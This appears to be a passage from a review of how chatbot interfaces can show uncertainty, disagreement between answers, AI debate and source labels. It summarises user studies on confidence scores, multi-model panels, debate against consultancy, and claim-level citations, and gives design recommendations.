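Suppose 10 of 100 claims are wrong, and the software marks half of the wrong claims and a fifth of the right ones, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.72. It marks 23 claims, 5 of them wrong. The 77 unmarked claims have an error rate of 6.5% instead of 10%, so readers have some reason to trust them more. But they contain the other 5 errors, which a reader who looks only at marked text will miss.

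### When the score is misleading

The harm from a bad score is clearest in the experiment by Fregosi and colleagues. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI, labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answers. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on ten puzzles. The label was helpful on eight puzzles, marking right advice as high confidence or wrong advice as low confidence. It was misleading on seven and medium on the other five.

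Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with helpful labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones. People accepted wrong advice more often when it had a high-confidence label. Those who had started with a wrong answer usually kept it when the right advice had a low-confidence label.

Fregosi and colleagues call the helpful labels "well-calibrated", but they count every high-confidence wrong answer as miscalibrated. Under the usual definition, a calibrated system that is right on 80% of its high-confidence answers is still wrong on one in five. No real confidence score could match the helpful condition, so the 20-point gap is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. The two conditions also used different puzzles in a fixed order, so some of the gap could come from the puzzles themselves.

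People also rated advice as more useful when it came with high confidence (2.48 on a four-point scale) than with low confidence (1.87). Companies that choose between designs by user ratings may therefore pick an overconfident one.

People can sometimes learn to correct for a biased confidence score. In an experiment by Li and Steyvers, people watched moving dots for one second and saw an AI's claim about which colour had the most, with a confidence score. They then judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the score was useful. The AI was right in half of the 50 rounds. Some people saw scores that were too high or too low, and one group saw reversed scores, where a low score meant the AI was probably right.

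| Type of score | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with scores that were consistently too high or too low as with the standard ones. They had also become better at telling right claims from wrong ones, not just more cautious. With overconfident scores, for example, the share of wrong claims they accepted fell from 62% to 19%, while they accepted 92% of the right ones. People found the reversed score much harder to use. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of that group were still at or below 60% accuracy, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

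The researchers' model explains why feedback matters. After each round, the reader compares the outcome, g (1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong), with the estimate v, and changes b and w in proportion to the error:

new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + β × (g − v) × log[c/(1 − c)]

The learning rates α and β differ between people, and between right and wrong outcomes. For illustration, suppose b and w start at their average values and both rates are 0.1. If the AI reports 90% and turns out to be wrong, b falls from 0.60 to 0.51 and w from 0.69 to 0.49. The next time the reader sees 90%, they treat it as 83% instead of 89%. If nobody tells the reader the outcome, g is missing and neither value changes.

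Chatbot users would find this much harder. Li and Steyvers made their scores unusually informative to help people learn, and an ideal observer could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. That corresponds to an AUC above 0.99, while most real detectors score about 0.6 to 0.8 on question answering. People learn less from each outcome when the signal is weaker, so they would need many more rounds. Real feedback is also slow or absent, and the manager won't know for years whether the boiler has paid for itself.

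### Why the results diverge

| Study | What determined the cue | How people could check | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Chance | Links and web search | Higher accuracy with first-person hedges |
| Steyvers and colleagues | The model's internal probabilities, in a simulation | Own knowledge only | Better discrimination, same final answers |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Stated confidence or token probabilities | Links and web search | No gain in accuracy |
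| Bo and colleagues (highlighting) | Token probabilities | Own reasoning only | Less wrong advice followed, no gain in accuracy |
| Fregosi and colleagues | The researchers, who knew the answers | Own reasoning only | Large gain with helpful labels, little with misleading ones |
| Li and Steyvers | Artificial scores that separated right from wrong almost perfectly | Not possible | Better discrimination after feedback |
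| Mei and colleagues | A model trained on labelled claims | Wikipedia and chatbots, five checks | Fewer wasted checks, no significant gain in correct verdicts |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the quality of the score. The clearest improvements in discrimination came from scores that were scripted, artificial or taken directly from a model's internal probabilities. The displays that had little effect used token probabilities for single words or a model's stated confidence, which is often too high. The random hedges in Kim and colleagues' study helped by making people rely less on a poor adviser, so their result doesn't contradict this pattern.

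A good score still won't improve decisions if users can't act on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews this research and separates three things that studies often treat as one: scepticism (noticing that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance. Nearly all the studies it reviews measured reliance, but few measured scepticism or verification. The success rates at each step multiply. Suppose a cue makes users doubt 80% of wrong answers, they check half of the ones they doubt, and a check exposes the error 60% of the time. Even if users correct every error they find, they will correct only 24% of the wrong answers. A cue that made them doubt every wrong answer would raise this to 30%, while making checks easy enough that they checked every answer they doubted would raise it to 48%.

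This may explain why the U-Lens list, which suggested how to check each point, saved so much effort compared with plain labels. Blanchard and colleagues similarly found that cues that make checking easier, such as links to sources, had more reliable effects than general warnings. In one study they describe, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. The step-by-step diagram shows that a cue can also replace checking, because people used its percentages in place of outside evidence. A low percentage should prompt the manager to call the heating engineer, but if a high one persuades the manager not to call, any error in the score will carry over into the decision.

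The other large difference between these studies is feedback. Only Li and Steyvers describe telling people after each judgement whether they had been right. In the others, people had to work out for themselves what a colour or percentage meant, often from fewer than ten answers.

### Whether to show uncertainty at all

Critics can object that many uncertainty displays, like the general warning in the 100-answer example, make people more cautious about right and wrong answers alike. Precise numbers also make the software seem more knowledgeable than it is. If seven of ten sampled answers agree, the interface might print "70%", but with so few samples, the 95% confidence interval for the model's true rate of giving that answer runs from about 40% to 89%. Even the true rate would measure how often the model gives that answer, not how likely the answer is to be right. "Fairly sure" is less misleading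 here, although readers will disagree about what it means.

Another objection is that honest scores may not be the most effective. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which people sometimes made better decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it was. This is plausible if readers discount extreme scores. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, the interface would have to show the average newcomer a score of about 5% to make them believe that a claim had a 20% chance of being right. But readers who got feedback would gradually learn what the scores meant, so the distortion would have to change with each reader's experience. Developers would also be showing figures they know to be false, which is hard to defend in medicine or law.

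The reply to the critics is that people use good scores well. Across three experiments, participants gained 20 points when labels were helpful, learned to correct a consistent bias within 50 rounds, and judged answers better when the wording matched the model's confidence. These results are a stronger reason to improve scores than to show current ones on every answer. None of the experiments tested a working chatbot with its real scores displayed, and in the one that used real model confidence, people's final answers did not improve. For now, the case for a display is strongest where a developer has tested the score on similar tasks and users can quickly check what it flags.

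### Design rules

- Test the score on the product's own model and tasks before showing it, and show nothing if it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Misleading labels removed nearly all the benefit of the AI's advice in the experiment by Fregosi and colleagues.
- Have software choose the hedge from a short, fixed list according to the score. Steyvers and colleagues found better discrimination when wording matched confidence, and Budescu's results support printing the numerical range beside each phrase.
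- Keep explanations of low-confidence claims short. In the same experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised readers' confidence but not their discrimination.
- Don't add hedges everywhere as a precaution. Kim and colleagues' random hedges helped because the AI was wrong half the time, and the first-person version put people off using the system.
- Mark claims instead of shading individual words. Villavicencio and colleagues found that a word heatmap raised agreement without raising accuracy, and Bo and colleagues found no overall benefit from highlighting.
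- Put a source link next to the score for each reasoning step, and record whether people open it. The diagram in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment reduced outside checking. Whether a closer link would restore it is untested.
- Turn low scores into a short, ranked list with a suggested check for each item, as Mei and colleagues did. Plant some errors in unmarked text during testing to see whether users still find them.
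- Show users how earlier scores turned out, and keep the meaning of a score the same when the model changes. Li and Steyvers's participants needed repeated feedback to learn what a score meant, and an update that changed its meaning would force users to start again.

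## Showing disagreement between answers, models and arguments

The building manager can see from a score such as 60% that a claim is doubtful, but not what else might be true. An interface can instead show the alternatives by collecting several answers from one model, putting answers from different models in columns, or having two copies of a model argue for rival answers while the manager judges between them.

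### Several answers from one model

Comparing answers by hand is tiring. In *RELIC*, Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) watched five people check a model's text by regenerating it. Nobody generated more than five versions per question, and one person said they would tend to trust the model if the first three agreed.

The RELIC system compares a model's sampled answers for the user. It splits the main answer into single claims, turns each claim into a question ("What is Rodrigo's nationality?") and looks for the reply in each of the other samples. It then groups the replies by meaning, as in semantic entropy. The user sees the main answer with small bars above its key words. Each bar shows the share of samples that support the word in blue, the share that contradict it in orange, and the share that don't mention it as a gap. Clicking a bar lists the alternatives and their counts, with links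 to the sentences they came from. The user can also edit the text and see how the bars change.

Ten people used RELIC to check a biography of Don Featherstone, who created the plastic pink flamingo. His birthplace was a different Massachusetts town in different samples, so two participants cut the town and kept the state, which is a sensible way to turn a fragile claim into a stable one. Participants disagreed about claims that most samples left out. Some deleted these claims, while others kept them unless another sample contradicted them. One participant enjoyed seeing "all orange bars turn into blue", which is a little worrying because an edit that does this only brings the text closer to what the model usually writes. The study had no comparison group, and it collected opinions of the tool but didn't score the edited biographies for accuracy.

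*One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024), a larger experiment from the same year, tested how disagreement affects readers. Its 252 participants read one, two or three passages by an "AI assistant" about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the right answer (the United Kingdom) and others gave Germany. People who saw conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable. They also scored higher on comprehension questions, mainly when they read two passages rather than three.

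The comprehension result is weaker than it sounds. Raw scores were similar for matching and conflicting passages, and conflicting passages showed a gain only after the researchers adjusted for how many passages were correct. Since a conflicting pair always contains one correct passage, the adjusted comparison seems to be with people who saw only incorrect ones. People who saw only correct passages scored higher than those who saw conflicting ones.

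People in the same experiment often changed their first guess to match the passages they saw. When every passage gave the same answer and it differed from their guess, they adopted it in 36 of 38 cases if it was right (95%) and 18 of 19 if it was wrong (95%). When three passages split two to one, they adopted the majority answer in 27 of 38 cases if it was right (71%) and 11 of 16 if it was wrong (69%). Disagreement made people more cautious, but there was no sign that it helped them tell a right majority from a wrong one. The numbers are small and come from a single question.

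*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* later studied contradictions within a single explanation. These contradictions reduced reliance on wrong answers, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). Often there is little conflict to show. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), chatbots scored political actions twice on the same day. The two scores had opposite signs in less than 1% of cases for Claude models and almost 4% for Gemini. Two different models scoring the same action on the same day gave opposite signs in about 4% of cases. A comparison screen for such questions would mostly show agreement, so its value depends heavily on how readers interpret agreement.

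### Answers from different models

Some commercial products already send one prompt to several models and show the replies side by side. The best controlled evidence on how people use several AI advisers comes from *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026). In the main study, 260 Japanese-speaking crowdworkers each made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to meet a partner again. For each prediction, participants recorded a guess, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. The advisers were decision trees, which are simple statistical models. Each was right on 70% of cases, and GPT-4o put the reasoning behind each prediction into words.

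Accuracy was higher with three advisers than with one on the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task (medians of 68% and 64%), but not on the reoffending task. With five advisers, accuracy was not significantly higher than with one on any task.

The next table covers cases from the three-adviser panels where the person's first guess differed from the majority's answer. The last column is one minus relative self-reliance.

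| Task | Panel | Switched to a right majority | Switched to a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Income | Split 2–1 | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending | Split 2–1 | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | Split 2–1 | 37% | 35% |

Unanimity roughly doubled people's willingness to switch, whether the advisers were right or wrong, so agreement also made people more likely to accept shared errors. When the advisers split, people were more cautious but barely better at telling right advice from wrong, much as in the Nobel experiment. Following a unanimous panel was still often sensible, because such panels were right more often than the participants. The researchers didn't assign cases to be unanimous or split, so some of the difference could come from the cases themselves. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found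 a similar pattern with chatbots. When the chatbot was right, people's agreement with it depended strongly on whether its answer matched another AI model's and their own knowledge.

How much agreement ought to count is a matter of arithmetic, at least in the simplest case. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and each adviser is right with probability p, independently of the others. If the majority leads by m votes:

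P(majority is right) = pᵐ / [pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ]

If each adviser is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), the majority answer has a 70% chance of being right when it leads by one vote, 93% when it leads by three and 99% when it leads by five. Two votes against one therefore provide as much evidence as a single adviser, and four against one provide as much as a unanimous three. When five advisers split 3–2, people's accuracy did not improve after they read the advice. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, but part of the reason may be that a 3–2 majority provides only as much evidence as one adviser, so people had little to gain from it.

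Real models share many of their errors, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and answer independently, a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time. If they all repeat one common source on half of the questions, and that source is also right 70% of the time, the figure falls to 76%. Models that talk to each other before answering are even less independent. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three copies of one model discussed 114 ethics questions. Giving one copy a false fact beforehand lowered the group's accuracy by about 16 points.

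### What a majority label hides

Suppose the building manager gives the boiler files to three models, A, B and C. An interface that only counts votes would show "3 of 3 agree" beside the first conclusion below and "2 of 3 agree" beside the second.

| | Is the boiler losing efficiency? | Replace it this year? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes. Gas use rose by 18%. | Yes. Boilers last about 15 years, and this one is 16 years old. |
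| B | Yes. Gas use rose by 18% between the winters. | Yes. It is past its normal life of 15 years. |
| C | Yes. Gas use is up 18%. | No. The log shows no service since March 2023. Service it first and see whether gas use falls. |

Judging only by the labels, the manager would question the second conclusion and accept the first. But the reasons show that the first is no firmer than before. All three models based it on the same rise in gas use, so their agreement counts as only one piece of evidence, and a cold winter would also explain the rise.

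A and B both apply a rule of thumb about boilers in general to the question of replacement. C's reason concerns this boiler, and the manager can check it by opening the log. If the log shows a missed service, booking one is a cheap way to test the disagreement. The minority answer has the better support here, but a vote count would have hidden it.

The side-by-side view works here because the reasons are short and the manager can check them. A manager who knew nothing about servicing, or couldn't open the log, would have to pick the answer that read best, so a vote count might be more useful to them.

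### Opposed arguments and a human judge

In the debate format, two copies of a model take turns defending opposite answers, and a person reads the exchange, may ask questions, and decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Proponents hope that defending a false answer is harder than exposing one. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which they assign a single model an answer to argue for, and that answer is correct half of the time.

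*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reviews the early experiments on debate. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges agreed more with a single adviser when it was stronger, so the judges' accuracy fell as the adviser improved. This made debate look attractive. Kenton and colleagues (2024) ran a tougher comparison, with weak language models as judges. When the single adviser could argue for the answer it favoured, debate had no consistent overall advantage, though it did help when that answer was wrong.

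In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on a subject about which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims such as "Homemade cloth masks are less effective than proper surgical ones". Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, went through three rounds with either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or one consultant, and then answered again. The models could cite reference sources. The researchers ran 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

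| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The ten-point difference in final accuracy is statistically significant overall, but not among sceptics alone. For people with mainstream views, much of the advantage of debate came from fewer switches from a right answer to a wrong one, which happened in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Confidence ratings were also more accurate after a debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 against 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better). Even the debate score is only slightly better than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering "50%" every time.

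Consultancy is a weak baseline, however. The consultant was designed to argue for the wrong answer half the time, while an ordinary chatbot gives the answer it rates as best. Debate's gain over normal use of a good chatbot could therefore be much smaller than its gain over consultancy.

### The 2025 study of confirmation bias

Recchia and colleagues tested a situation closer to normal use. They worried that people who know an AI is usually right will look for reasons to agree with it, a form of confirmation bias. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The researchers had already asked the model every question directly and recorded its "guess". They chose the questions so that the guess was right on exactly three of each person's four. Participants knew only that the model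 was usually but not always correct.

Everyone first gave their own answer as a probability. Half then read two arguments by a language model, one for each option. Everyone then questioned GPT-3.5 freely before giving a final probability. They typically spent about seven minutes per question in total.

Both groups moved towards the model's guess, but those who had read the two arguments moved less. Their log-odds shifted by 1.07 on average, compared with 1.60 for the others. Someone starting at 50% would end at 74% with the arguments and 83% without them. When the guess was wrong, the group with arguments was significantly more accurate. They had read a case for the other option, which gave them a specific reason not to settle on the chatbot's first answer.

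Across both groups, people reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases with a wrong guess. In 20 of these, the chatbot switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. As Recchia and colleagues point out, looking for contradictions would not expose a consistent error.

Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. The model alone scored 75%. An overall benefit was hard to detect mainly because the model's guess was wrong on only one question in four. A gain of 12 points on those questions adds just three points to the total, and each person answered only four questions. The study found no clear loss of accuracy where the guess was right, so a small overall benefit remains possible.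 The advantage on wrong guesses came from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, and it needs repeating.

Brier scores were worse with the arguments (0.376 against 0.329), because people without them put more confidence in a model that was right three times out of four. Rahman and colleagues found the opposite, most likely because their comparison group was different. Doubting an adviser that is wrong half the time improves a person's probability estimates, but doubting one that is wrong a quarter of the time can make them worse.

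In the second study, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by the same model to help them test its answer. Those with the list answered 73% of questions correctly, and the others 74%. After their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

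Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a model had beaten both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model did worse. Participants overall may have done well just by answering what they knew and deferring to the model on everything else. That strategy helps less as models come to know more than their users.

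### Devil's-advocate assistants

A devil's advocate argues against whatever view a group is leaning towards. If four members of a hiring panel favour the same candidate, an assistant in their chat could post the best case against her. The role appeals to designers because software can disagree without the social consequences a person might face from colleagues.

Tsuchiya and Baba found that when individuals had five advisers, a single dissenter made them follow the majority less often on two of the three tasks. This gives only some idea of what to expect from a devil's advocate, because those dissenters had drawn a different conclusion from the data, whereas a devil's advocate is assigned to object.

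The consultancy sessions run by Rahman and colleagues come closer, because in 223 of them the consultant happened to argue against the person's first answer. The consultant was right in 83 of these sessions, where it corrected 62 people, and wrong in the other 140, where it misled 71. People's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. On many questions people are usually right, so an assistant that always opposes them will mostly argue for the wrong answer. In a group, other members can challenge the assistant's argument, which may limit the harm.

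A safer version would challenge the group's reasons without defending the opposite conclusion. For example, it could ask the hiring panel which of its four members had read the candidate's references. The answer would show whether the four votes reflect four separate judgements or only one, and the question would not undermine a good choice.

### False balance

Disagreement is informative when the answers were reached separately, their errors are at least partly independent, and the reader can weigh the reasons. An interface creates false balance when it gives two answers equal space although the evidence strongly favours one. Debate is especially prone to this, because a model assigned to defend an answer will produce an argument whether or not the answer is right. The existence of an argument is therefore no evidence for the answer, and only its quality can help. A debater asked to deny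 that the boiler's last service was in March 2023 could suggest that the engineer made a later visit without logging it. That is possible, but the manager would still be wrong to treat the date as an open question.

If a model is right on 95% of such questions, a reader who gives each answer a 95% chance of being right has a Brier score of about 0.05. If reading two equally polished arguments lowers that estimate to 60%, the score worsens to 0.17. People who read both arguments in the study by Recchia and colleagues had worse Brier scores, which fits this pattern, though the researchers did not set out to test it.

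A designer can reduce the risk by starting a debate only where separate attempts or different models have already reached different answers. The display should also state how many answers fell on each side, since a 19-to-1 split and an 11-to-9 split look the same in two columns. A grid showing how each piece of evidence bears on each rival answer would take more work to read, but would make it harder to mistake a weak case for an equally strong one.

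Some disagreement between answers comes entirely from the instructions given to the model. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) propose showing several personas at once, each with its own perspective or expertise, typically all running on the same model. They argue that this would keep users thinking and expose them to a wider range of values. Their paper is a review without an experiment, and they note that most work on such pluralistic systems relies on automated scores or expert ratings instead of real users. When the personas share a model, their agreement on a factual question is not independent confirmation. The idea suits questions like whether a film is "appropriate" for a child, where a parent could compare a strict reading with a lenient one and choose the meaning they had in mind.

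## Marking what a claim rests on

Comparing the three models' answers about the boiler helped only because the manager could read the reasons behind them. An interface can show those reasons by labelling each claim as sourced, inferred, assumed or guessed, and attaching the evidence. A label such as "inferred from two winters of gas bills" gives the manager something to check, which a score of 60% does not.

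### Rules from climate science, intelligence and medicine

People who write reports for decision-makers already use labels like these. The IPCC rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. It combines these ratings into a confidence level, from very low to very high. Confidence here is a judgement about the basis of a finding, not a probability, which the panel rates on a separate scale. In these terms, the three models' conclusion that the boiler was losing efficiency had high agreement but limited evidence.

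Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US standard for intelligence analysis, requires analysts to distinguish information from their own assumptions and judgements. They must state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information, and explain what would follow if it proved wrong. They also must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers could confuse the two.

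Many medical guidelines use a system called GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as bias, imprecise results or conflicting studies, and occasionally raise it, for example when an effect is very large. They grade the strength of a recommendation separately, because doctors sometimes have good reason to act on weak evidence.

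Definitions of such terms help only if readers see them. In a 2019 experiment with 924 people, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the probability terms in the US directive. Readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time with no guide and 66% of the time when the range followed the term in brackets. A table that opened with a click, or a note that appeared when readers hovered over the term, made little difference. An AI interface should therefore print a label's meaning in the answer rather than behind an icon. Even an official term needs its range beside it, because "likely" starts at 55% in the directive and at 66% in the IPCC's scale.

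In medicine, a 2007 trial by Elie Akl and colleagues found that health consumers understood the strength of a recommendation better when it was shown with symbols rather than numbers. All this research concerns ratings and probability words. A chatbot's reader would need labels that separate assumptions from judgements, and there is much less evidence on whether readers can use those.

### Labelling a short answer

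Suppose a family wants to hire a bouncy castle for a party at a village hall on 14 June. The hall's treasurer uploads the hall's insurance policy and a certificate from the castle company, and asks a chatbot whether the hall would be insured. The chatbot answers: "Yes. Your policy covers inflatables if the supplier has at least £5 million of liability insurance. The supplier's certificate shows £5 million, so the hall is covered. Extra protection would cost about £60."

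| Claim | Label | What the interface attaches |
|---|---|---|
| The policy covers inflatables if the supplier has £5 million of insurance. | Sourced | The sentence from page 7 of the policy |
| The supplier has £5 million of insurance. | Sourced | The line from the certificate |
| The hall is covered. | Inferred | Links to the claims it depends on |
| The certificate will still be valid on 14 June. | Assumed | The conclusion that depends on it |
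| Extra protection would cost about £60. | Guessed | A note that neither document gives a price |

The chatbot's conclusion depends on the claim about 14 June, which it never wrote. A system that labelled only the sentences on the screen would miss that claim. The US directive's rule about assumptions is meant for such cases.

A model can write the labels, but they will be as fallible as the rest of its text. An automated evidence check can test a "sourced" label by comparing the claim with the passage. An "assumed" label is harder to test, because a person or program first has to notice what is missing.

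### Accurate sources and wrong conclusions

Suppose the sentence on page 7 also requires a trained attendant, and the family plans to supervise the castle themselves. The chatbot has cited a real passage about inflatables and given the right page number, but the passage doesn't support the claim as written. A link alone would look like proof. Printing the sentence beside the claim would give the treasurer a fair chance of noticing the attendant requirement, and a label such as "partly supported" would help even more.

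*Epistemic Alignment*, a paper by Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025), lists several ways a citation can fail. The source may not exist, may be inaccessible, may not support the claim, or may support it but be unreliable. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment in which even random citations raised people's trust. A "sourced" label that only confirms a link is present could therefore do harm.

An inference can be wrong even when every source is accurate. If the certificate expires on 31 May, the chatbot has quoted both documents correctly but reached a false conclusion. Suppose each quoted claim has a 98% chance of being right and the assumption about the date has an 85% chance. If these are independent, the chance that the whole argument holds is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.85, or about 82%. A reader who sees only the two source links might put it at 96%. The "inferred" label should therefore list assumptions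 along with sources, and shouldn't use the colour or tick that marks a sourced claim.

### Language that sounds sourced

Without labels, chatbots often refer to evidence in ways that readers can't check, with phrases such as "according to the official notice". In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations, each consisting of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of them, the answer made a claim or recommendation that someone could check. Of those answers, 31.9% invoked research, reports, experts or another authority, and 1.33% gave an explicit web address. The two were almost uncorrelated, so an answer that invoked an authority was hardly more likely to contain a link.

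Both percentages need adjusting. The software looked for set phrases, and in a small check only about 67% of the answers it flagged invoked an authority. That would reduce 31.9% to about 21%, before counting any cases the software missed. The figure for links probably understates what users saw, because the collections don't preserve everything that was on the screen. Only 0.5% of the answers from Perplexity, an AI search engine, contained a web address in these records, although Perplexity normally displays its sources. The true gap is therefore probably narrower than the raw ratio of 24 to 1.

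Biswas and Lin also used a language model to classify the users' replies. In 28.7% of the 368,644 exchanges, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. Both reactions were somewhat more common after language invoking authority, but the language may not have caused them. Chatbots may mention authorities more often on disputed subjects, where users would ask more questions anyway. The wording and links in an answer predicted the user's reaction only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55.

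The records don't include clicks or show whether an answer was right, and someone who moved on without comment may have checked it elsewhere. The records are still good evidence that an answer can sound sourced without giving a source, but finding out how real sources affect readers takes an experiment.

### What sources and explanations do to readers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT in June 2024. Each person answered three questions while thinking aloud, and could send as many messages as they liked. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and people agreed with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13, and people agreed with it in nine of those, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7. They then tried follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation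 or challenging the answer. Their final answer stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases.

Sources seemed to help more than follow-up prompts. Across both rounds, people overcame a wrong answer from ChatGPT 11 times, and in seven of those they had checked sources. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer until the sources revealed the error. An "assumed" label on the board size would also have shown the participant what to check.

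The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people in the United States. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions, with two options each, after reading a prepared answer from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. An answer could come with an explanation, three clickable links, both or neither. The links were real and relevant, and the linked pages were mostly accurate.

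The experiment measured the acceptance rates in the table. The other columns are calculated from those rates, and the last one assumes that the rates for right and wrong answers would each stay the same if Theta were right 90% of the time.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Final accuracy, AI 50% right | Final accuracy, AI 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
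| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Links raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, as a good scaffold should. The negative d′ values, which mean people did worse than chance, come from the choice of questions. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had known the answers, so the wrong ones often sounded more plausible. Links brought people from below chance to slightly above it, which is still far from reliable judgement.

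With these acceptance rates, links alone give higher accuracy when the AI is right less than about 57% of the time, and links with an explanation do better above that. Most products should be well above 57%, so removing explanations to prevent overreliance could easily lower accuracy.

People opened a link in only 26% of the cases where they had one, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When they opened one beside a wrong answer, they got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they didn't. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. They still accepted the wrong answer in 63% of cases, though accurate information was often one click away.

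Some of the benefit may also have come from participants treating missing links as a warning. In written comments, 29 of them said they had rejected an answer because it had no sources, although the researchers had assigned the links at random. In a real product, a claim without a source may be common knowledge, a sound inference or a guess. Separate labels for these would stop readers from treating them all the same way.

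### Matching each claim to its evidence

When a chatbot links to a whole article, the reader has to find the relevant sentence. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that does some of this searching for researchers. The software splits each source paper and each chatbot answer into separate claims, then matches them. Clicking a claim in the answer shows the matching claim from a paper, with its evidence. Red cards list the papers' relevant claims that the answer left out, and a bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers.

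The team tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each edited two AI-written texts about missions to Mars, one with PaperTrail and one with an ordinary interface that linked sentences to passages in the papers.

| Measure | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model, out of 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the edited text to the AI's draft (1 means no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 (not significantly different) |
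| Confidence in the result, out of 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 (not significantly different) |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust and usability fell significantly, but people kept about as much of the AI's draft as before, which Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe as a gap between trust and behaviour. Participants were supposed to finish each task in about 20 minutes, and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to answer a question. One participant wrote that they had "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

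The result is limited evidence against claim-level labels, because similarity to the draft measures how many words people changed, not whether they corrected the errors. Someone who checked every claim, found the draft accurate and left it alone would get the same score as someone who checked nothing. With 26 people and widely varying scores, the study could also have missed a moderate change in editing. The fall in trust is hard to interpret too, since the study doesn't show whether people trusted only the weak claims less, or all of the claims.

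PaperTrail's labels were also imperfect. Its claim extraction recovered 62% of the claims listed in one existing dataset and 88% in another. The software flagged unsupported evidence by measuring how similar a passage was to text in the papers. Similarity is a poor measure of support, because a passage about the bouncy castle that leaves out the attendant would still closely resemble the policy.

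### Displayed reasoning as a label

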